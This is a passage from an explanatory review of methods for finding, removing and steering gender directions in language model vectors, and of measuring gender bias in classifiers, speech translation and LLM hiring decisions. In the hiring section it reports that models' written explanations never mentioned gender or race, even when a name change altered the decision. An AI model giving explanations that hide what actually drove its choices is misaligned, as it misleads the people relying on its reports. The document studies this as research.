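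Kumar and colleagues recommend a check that does address tilt: applying the removal to a model known not to use the property. If the model's behaviour changes, the method is removing something else. In the four-word example, the SVM direction fails this check and the mean difference passes. But the mean difference also fails if the stereotypical words outnumber the others three to one. In that case, mean projection lowers the male engineer's output to 0.6 and LEACE lowers it to 0.5.

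Balancing the examples and finding the direction within one occupation both help. An SVM trained only on the male and female nurse finds the gender axis exactly, because those two words differ only in gender. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a lack of correlation between the property and the task kept the classifier from collapsing on one of the real data sets, but enough rounds of INLP still destroyed it on the artificial data.

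### Adding, swapping and reversing gender

Instead of removing gender, researchers can change it. They can add a multiple of the gender direction, or replace one vector's component along it with another's. If u is a gender direction of length 1, x is the vector for *engineer* in a sentence about a man, and s is the vector from the same sentence about a woman, swapping gives:

x′ = x + (u·s − u·x)u

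If the model uses the direction, its output should move towards the output for the woman. This shift is more informative than a drop in performance, because the output has to change in a predicted way.

The strongest recent evidence for gender in language models comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They asked eight open chat models to state the gender in a sentence, and used the answers to build a direction. The direction runs from the average vector of prompts answered as male to the average vector of prompts answered as female, with more weight on prompts where the model leaned more strongly. They then projected this direction out at one layer and measured the typical gap between the probabilities of female and male answers.

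| Model | Original gap | Ordinary mean difference removed | Weighted direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The paper calls this gap a bias score, but about half of the sentences kept their gendered words, and *female* is the right answer when those words refer to a woman. A score near zero therefore partly means that the model can no longer identify the stated gender. The results provide good evidence that the models use the direction to answer this question, but little evidence about stereotypes.

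A test on another task is more convincing. Cyberey and colleagues had Qwen-1.8B choose pronouns in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Scores along the direction from the earlier task still correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns. Most scores were positive even when the model preferred *he*, so the zero point was in the wrong place and removing the direction worked poorly. The team corrected the zero point by first subtracting the average vector of a third of the sentences.

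They then reversed each vector's component along the direction by subtracting it twice. The model's pronoun preferences became a mirror image of the originals. Damage to the vectors could weaken the preferences but would be unlikely to reverse them, so the model was probably using this direction or a closely related one. With the direction removed, Qwen-1.8B also gave more similar job titles to people with feminine and masculine names, and the gaps for *nurse*, *doctor* and *software engineer* narrowed.

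Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed and added gender in models that take images as input. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible and asked it to guess *male* or *female*. Projecting out a gender direction at layer 16 lowered the share of *female* answers from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the change for librarians is two pictures. Across the four occupations, *female* answers fell from 44 to 28 out of 80.

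Adding a female direction at the middle layers had a larger effect. The share of *female* answers rose from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations with 30 pictures each. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few percentage points, and adding the female direction at late layers had no effect. The two experiments used different directions, one from words and the other from pictures of visibly female and male people, so they don't show that removing and adding the same direction have opposite effects.

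### Steering along a direction the model doesn't normally use

Pushing vectors along a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. In the model that outputs only occupation, replacing the male engineer's component along the SVM direction with the female engineer's moves his vector from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This changes the output from 1 to −1, the output for a nurse. Replacing his whole vector with hers leaves the output at 1. If swapping one component has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, something is wrong with the direction.

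*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a failure that is harder to detect. Its example uses three numbers, which we can adapt to gender. The first number is 1 for men and −1 for women, but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0. The third is also 1 for men and −1 for women, and the model uses it:

output = 2 × second number + third number

The model outputs 1 for a man at (1, 0, 1) and −1 for a woman at (−1, 0, −1). Suppose a direction combines the first two numbers equally. Replacing the man's component along this direction with the woman's gives (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes −1, the same as hers. But the third number, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed. The swap changed the output by giving the second number a value it never has in ordinary use.

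To detect this, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends dropping the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeating the swap. Here that leaves only the second number, which is 0 for both people, so the effect disappears. Comparing the swap with replacing the whole vector wouldn't reveal the problem here, because both give −1, but it does in some real cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* points to one in which a swap along a misleading direction reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole output of the same layer increased it by 8%.

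The size of a change can also be a warning sign. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) copied OLMo-7B's activations for the word *male* into a middle layer while the model wrote descriptions of patients. The copied activations did not change the patients' gender at their natural size, but they made every patient male when scaled to at least twice that size. This shows that the layer can control the gender in the text, but not that it does so at ordinary strength. A test can still mislead when the change is a natural size. A swap never moves a vector further than the distance between the two originals, yet it gives a misleading result in the three-number example.

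Training also affects whether a probe's direction can steer the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that don't steer faithfully. One of its tests uses people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already found a direction for birth year that changes the model's answers, so if a probe's direction fails to change them, the problem is with the probe. This is another reason to compare an SVM's direction with a difference of means before concluding that a model doesn't use gender.

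### Changing the input

Researchers can test the model without choosing a direction by changing *he* to *she*, or one name to another, in the text itself. The model then computes new vectors from the edited text, so the test can't produce vectors that no text would. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of original and edited texts instead of removing directions, though the result depends on how well the pairs cover the ways text expresses gender.

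Van Koevering and Field varied both the writing style and the sign-off name of each request, and the name made no significant difference to the drafts in either style. They conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it to write the draft. The probe and the drafts seem to come from different models, so this conclusion still needs to be tested on a single model.

Their experiment with style comes closer to such a test. They added the style probe's direction to the vectors of the small Llama model, and the model's text contained more hedging, as expected. But the text was coherent only within a narrow range of strengths, which suggests that the direction also affects information the model needs for writing in general.

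Changing the input shows whether gender matters somewhere in the model, but not which direction carries the effect. Swapping names can also change more than gender, because a name may suggest age or social class. To test whether the gender direction carries the effect, we can change *he* to *she*, record how the output changes, and repeat the comparison with that direction removed from both versions. If the difference disappears while the rest of the output stays much the same, the direction probably carried it. In the model that outputs only occupation, replacing the male engineer with the female engineer doesn't change the output, so there is no gender effect for the SVM direction to explain.

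## Comparing the classifier's result with how people are treated

The tests in the previous section can show that a model uses gender, but not whether anyone is worse off as a result. A translation system has to use the speaker's gender to translate "I was born" into French correctly, while a hiring system that uses an applicant's gender is probably discriminating. To find outcome bias, researchers have to compare the system's decisions about women with its decisions about men.

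### The gap in true positive rates

For a system that sorts people into categories, a common measure is how often it recognises women and men who really belong in a category. If the categories are professions, the gap in true positive rates for profession y is:

gap(y) = P(system predicts y | woman in profession y) − P(system predicts y | man in profession y)

Suppose a classifier reads the biographies of 200 surgeons, 40 women and 160 men. It labels 28 of the women and 136 of the men as surgeons. The true positive rate is 0.70 for women and 0.85 for men, a gap of −0.15. The overall accuracy of 82% does not show this gap.

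If the same classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is +0.10. Averaging the two gaps gives −0.025, because they nearly cancel. Researchers therefore often use the root mean square, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Here it is 0.127.

We can't calculate these gaps from the vectors alone, because they also depend on the weights and thresholds of the classifier that makes the decisions. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) showed this with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They froze the model and trained only a final layer to predict professions from biographies. When they trained that layer on equal numbers of women and men in each profession, several measures of outcome bias fell, but the vectors had not changed, so a gender probe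 on them would not have detected the improvement.

The comparison also depends on which error rate is used. Precision, the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses, can differ between women and men even if the classifier treats them identically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, and the classifier recognises 80% of nurses and mislabels 1% of everyone else as nurses, whatever their gender. The true positive rate is 80% for both groups, but precision is about 90% for women and 45% for men because fewer of the men are nurses.

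In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) saw this effect in real biographies. In the original test set, the gap in precision had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in a profession. After they balanced the test set by gender within each profession, the same model's correlation was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. The correlation for true positive rates barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. The reversal makes sense if the classifier labels women as nurses too often, since those false positives lower its precision for women in a balanced test set.

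### Removing gender from biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether removing gender from vectors narrows the gap. They used 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions, from a collection that Maria De-Arteaga and others had scraped from the web. A logistic regression predicted each person's profession from one of three kinds of vector: word counts, a sum of static FastText word embeddings, or a single BERT vector for the whole biography. They then removed gender with INLP, the repeated projection described earlier, and retrained the logistic regression.

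| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Profession accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Root-mean-square gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Root-mean-square gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women, before | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women, after | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.470 |

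With BERT vectors, removal cut the gap by about half and lowered accuracy by nearly six points. Some of that drop in accuracy may have little to do with gender, because 300 rounds of INLP remove 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 300 random directions for comparison would show how much of the drop comes from losing dimensions alone.

Before gender information was removed from the vectors, the classifier recognised women more reliably than men in professions with many women, and less reliably in professions with few. With BERT vectors, the share of women in a profession accounted for 78% of the variation in this gap before removal and 22% after. De-Arteaga's team had tried the simpler remedy of deleting names and pronouns from the text. With word vectors, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was still 0.71, so the rest of a biography evidently contains many clues to gender.

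### Why a gap remains

After the removal, women and men get the same average score, but equal averages can still lead to unequal decisions, as in the earlier unbalanced example. This can happen when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, a difference that a linear projection can leave in place. Suppose that female and male nurses both average 1 on the nurse score, the scores are normally distributed, and the threshold is 0. If the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men, the classifier recognises 84% of the women and 69% of the men.

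The averages may not be quite equal either, because the true positive rate is calculated within one profession, where gender can still be predictable. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on a single profession for this reason, but with 300 rounds and 28 professions, each profession got only about 11 rounds, which may be too few. The removed directions also come from the training biographies, so they will fit new ones less well.

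The method aims for a classifier that is oblivious to gender, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge isn't the same as equal true positive rates. If female surgeons write less about operations than male surgeons do, a classifier that relies only on mentions of operations will recognise a smaller share of the women than of the men. To close that gap, the projection would have to delete some of the information that identifies a surgeon.

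### Whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in applications

Measuring outcomes takes more work than measuring vectors, since it requires a complete system and test data that includes people's genders. Researchers could skip this work if a score computed from the vectors reliably predicted outcomes. Van der Wal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between two bias measures, but both came from inside the model, so the result doesn't show whether a vector score predicts outcomes.

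Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran a large test of whether bias in embeddings correlates with bias in the systems that use them, reported in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and FastText embeddings and measured their bias with WEAT, the word association test. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by dropping up to 5% of the training sentences or by moving words such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart. They used each version in a system that detects hate speech or one that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured the gaps in precision and recall (also called the true positive rate).

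Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with performance gaps. In pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive for models using word2vec embeddings, but not significant for those using FastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap after changes to the finished embeddings, but negatively after changes to the training text. In Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender.

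Two years later, Orgad and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different measure. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on a biography task and a pronoun task, using either the original training data or versions altered to reduce bias. They then scored how easily a probe could learn to predict gender from each model's vectors, with higher scores when the probe needed fewer examples. The table shows how much of the variation in outcome bias this score explained (R², where 1 means all of it).

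| Outcome measure, summed over professions | Pronouns | Biographies | Biographies, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.817 | 0.049 | 0.449 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.844 | 0.353 | 0.046 |
| Gap in precision | 0.817 | 0.150 | 0.291 |

A contextual version of WEAT did much worse on the pronoun task, with values between 0.26 and 0.30 for the same three gaps.

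The last column comes from an experiment that tested whether the reduction in bias was superficial. The team froze each model except for its last layer, which they retrained on the original, unbalanced biographies. In the model trained on balanced data, retraining raised the correlation between the gap and the share of women from 0.32 to 0.70, close to the ordinary model's 0.76. A third model, trained on biographies without names and gendered words, had the lowest probe score and hardly changed. So the probe score was a poor measure of a system's current bias, but it better indicated how biased the system could become if someone reused its vectors.

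The high values for pronouns are weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the four training conditions had little effect on either measure, and the other two lowered both, so the points form two clusters, which a line will almost always fit well. The probe for this task also predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession, which is also the subject of the pronoun test. The probe for biographies predicted the gender of the person described, which it can learn from the pronouns in the text. Even a RoBERTa with random weights scored higher on this measure than the ordinary fine-tuned model, 5.6 against 4.1.

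The two studies also differ in what they changed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the embeddings and looked for an effect on the application, while Orgad and colleagues altered the application's training data and looked for an effect on the vectors. Changing the training data can directly affect both the vectors and the application's results, so a correlation is more likely in the second study.

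The choice of test material seems to matter most. When Orgad and Belinkov measured the probe score of the same biography models on sentences from the pronoun test instead of on biographies, its R² with one measure of outcome bias fell from 0.567 to 0.025. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in the pronoun task, but still little or none with bias in hate-speech detection. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score (F1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on the biographies and found that some internal measures tracked outcome bias well and others didn't,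 partly because they used different sentence templates.

Recent models can have a strong association that barely affects their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on the social class suggested by Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 percentage points more probability on high status for elite surnames than for common ones. When it scored applications that were identical except for the surname, the surname made practically no difference. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at 0.20 with its effect on decisions.

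With eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself. The near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence, since five models met a preset standard for having no meaningful effect. The study is about class rather than gender, and it measured associations from the models' answers, not their vectors.

### When correct treatment requires gender

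Removing gender information can also make a system less fair. English "I was born" becomes *je suis née* in French if the speaker is a woman and *je suis né* if the speaker is a man. When a system translates speech, the speaker's voice may be the only clue to which form is right, so a system that ignores gender in the voice may choose the wrong one.

*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. One is a traditional encoder-decoder model trained as a whole to translate speech. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter that compresses the speech vectors. For each system, the team trained a probe to predict from the final speech vectors whether the speaker goes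 by *she* or *he*. The probe learns how much weight to give each moment of the recording and then applies a linear layer, so it is somewhat more flexible than a plain linear classifier.

The table shows the probe's F1 score (chance is about 50 here) and the share of words about the speaker that the system put in the masculine. All figures are averages over the three languages.

| System | Probe F1 | Masculine for women | Masculine for men | Difference |
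|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 86% | 90% | 5 points |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 49% | 75% | 26 points |
| Encoder-decoder | 95 | 21% | 92% | 71 points |

Models that encoded gender more weakly used masculine forms more often. SeamlessM4T, whose vectors contain almost no gender information, used the masculine for nearly everyone and gave women the right form only 14% of the time. The encoder-decoder model gave women the right form 79% of the time. It was the worst of the three at translation overall, so translation quality doesn't explain its higher accuracy for women.

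Fucci and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 between the probe's score and the accuracy of gender translation, but this is based on only nine points, three languages for each of three systems, so it is closer to a comparison of three cases. It also isn't evidence about the masculine default. With equal numbers of women and men, overall accuracy is 50% plus half of the difference in the last column. A system that can't detect gender will therefore be right about half the time, whether it always uses the masculine, always uses the feminine or chooses at random. Poor encoding explains why such a system has to guess, but it doesn't explain a preference for the masculine.

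To find the source of the guess, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the decoder had only its knowledge of the target language. They found a strong masculine bias. For the average word in the test, about 70% of its occurrences in the training data were masculine. Given the speaker's audio, the encoder-decoder model could still override this imbalance, and between 86% and 92% of the feminine forms it produced were less common in its training data than the masculine forms of the same words.

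The same study also tested whether the models use gender information from the voice, which a probe can't show. The researchers hid the parts of the recording that most influenced the choice between masculine and feminine forms. Hiding 1% to 20% of these parts reversed the predicted gender in 37% to 47% of examples, depending on the model and language. The encoder-decoder model used the voice around first-person pronouns such as *I*, and pitch mattered less than the voice's resonances.

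In this task, correct treatment requires readable gender, because no decoder could give women and men different forms if the vectors for their voices were indistinguishable. But readable gender isn't sufficient, since the encoder-decoder model still got 21% of words wrong for women and 8% for men, a gap in true positive rates of −0.14. The probe's score also depends on where researchers attach it. In ZeroSwot, a probe scored 90 before the adapter and 61 after it. The first score alone would have suggested that the system encodes the speaker's gender very well.

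A system that treats people correctly on average can still rely on a bad proxy. A voice doesn't reveal how a person identifies, and Fucci and colleagues point out that errors are especially likely for transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. They judged translations by the pronouns that speakers had declared for themselves. A product could ask speakers for their pronouns instead of guessing from their voices.

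### Hiring decisions

An applicant's gender should not affect whether they get an interview. Researchers can test this without knowing who is qualified by sending the system the same résumé under a woman's name and a man's name, with any pronouns changed to match, and comparing the interview rates. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference must come from the name or pronouns.

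Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real résumés for information technology jobs, with names that signalled gender and race. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With the simple prompt, these warnings seemed to work. The realistic prompt also named the employer and described its culture, using text from the careers pages of companies such as Meta.

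They then edited the vectors of four open models. For each layer, they took the difference between the average vectors for the two genders in a separate set of artificial texts, and divided each number by its standard deviation. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two genders along it, the edit is:

x′ = x − (u·x − m)u

This edit is the earlier projection, except that it moves every vector to the neutral midpoint instead of to zero, which avoids the problem of a misplaced zero point. Moving vectors to zero had damaged Gemma-3 models so much that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks made the same midpoint edit for race, at every word and in every layer.

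The table shows by how many percentage points women's interview rate exceeded men's, averaged over the four warnings.

| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt (Meta) | Realistic prompt, vectors edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The gaps for race were larger, reaching about 12 points in favour of Black candidates in Mistral. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured women by about 3 to 6 points with the Meta prompt. The largest gender gap appeared when Gemini had to explain its reasoning and accept only the top 10% of candidates. With one of the warnings, it chose 36% of the men and 50% of the women. The models' written explanations never mentioned gender or race, even for 63 résumés where changing the name changed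 Claude Sonnet 4's decision.

The edit used directions found in artificial texts and reduced the gaps on real résumés, which is good evidence that the open models used these directions. It changed gender and race together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gender. Some failures also don't show in the averages. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit increased the gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points under one warning, and under another it reversed the gap to 3.2 points in favour of men.

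The edit seems to have changed more than bias. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but even Black candidates, the favoured group, had a rate of only 58.6% before the edit, so treating everyone as well as that group would not have raised the average to 67%. The model also lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while the other models lost about one point or less. The study was also limited to one field of work, two genders and two racial groups, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions.

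Changing a name can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that systems for ranking applicants can be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. Random instability of this kind should help women about as often as men, so it mostly cancels out when women's and men's interview rates are compared. But it still adds to a count of changed decisions, so that count needs a baseline, such as how many decisions change when one woman's name is swapped for another's.

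Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used the same hiring task to look for bias that does not appear in the model's output. They built a direction from sentences by self-described experts and novices. Adding it to the vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%, so the direction can control the decision. In a separate test with professional questions, they report that a user's stated gender, race or income shifted the model's vectors along this direction, even when the reading level of its answers stayed the same. The evidence for gender is weak, because they report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption of their main comparison.

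The direction of the bias is also hard to predict from embeddings. Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women in technology jobs, whereas someone who knew only that *programmer* scores as male would expect a preference for men. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent paired applications to models from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, with 48,048 pairs per model for gender. They found that both gender and race bias had reversed across generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, notes that most recent tests find a preference for women, but that the wording of the job advertisement may change the direction of the bias. An employer would therefore need to repeat the test with its own advertisements whenever it changes models.
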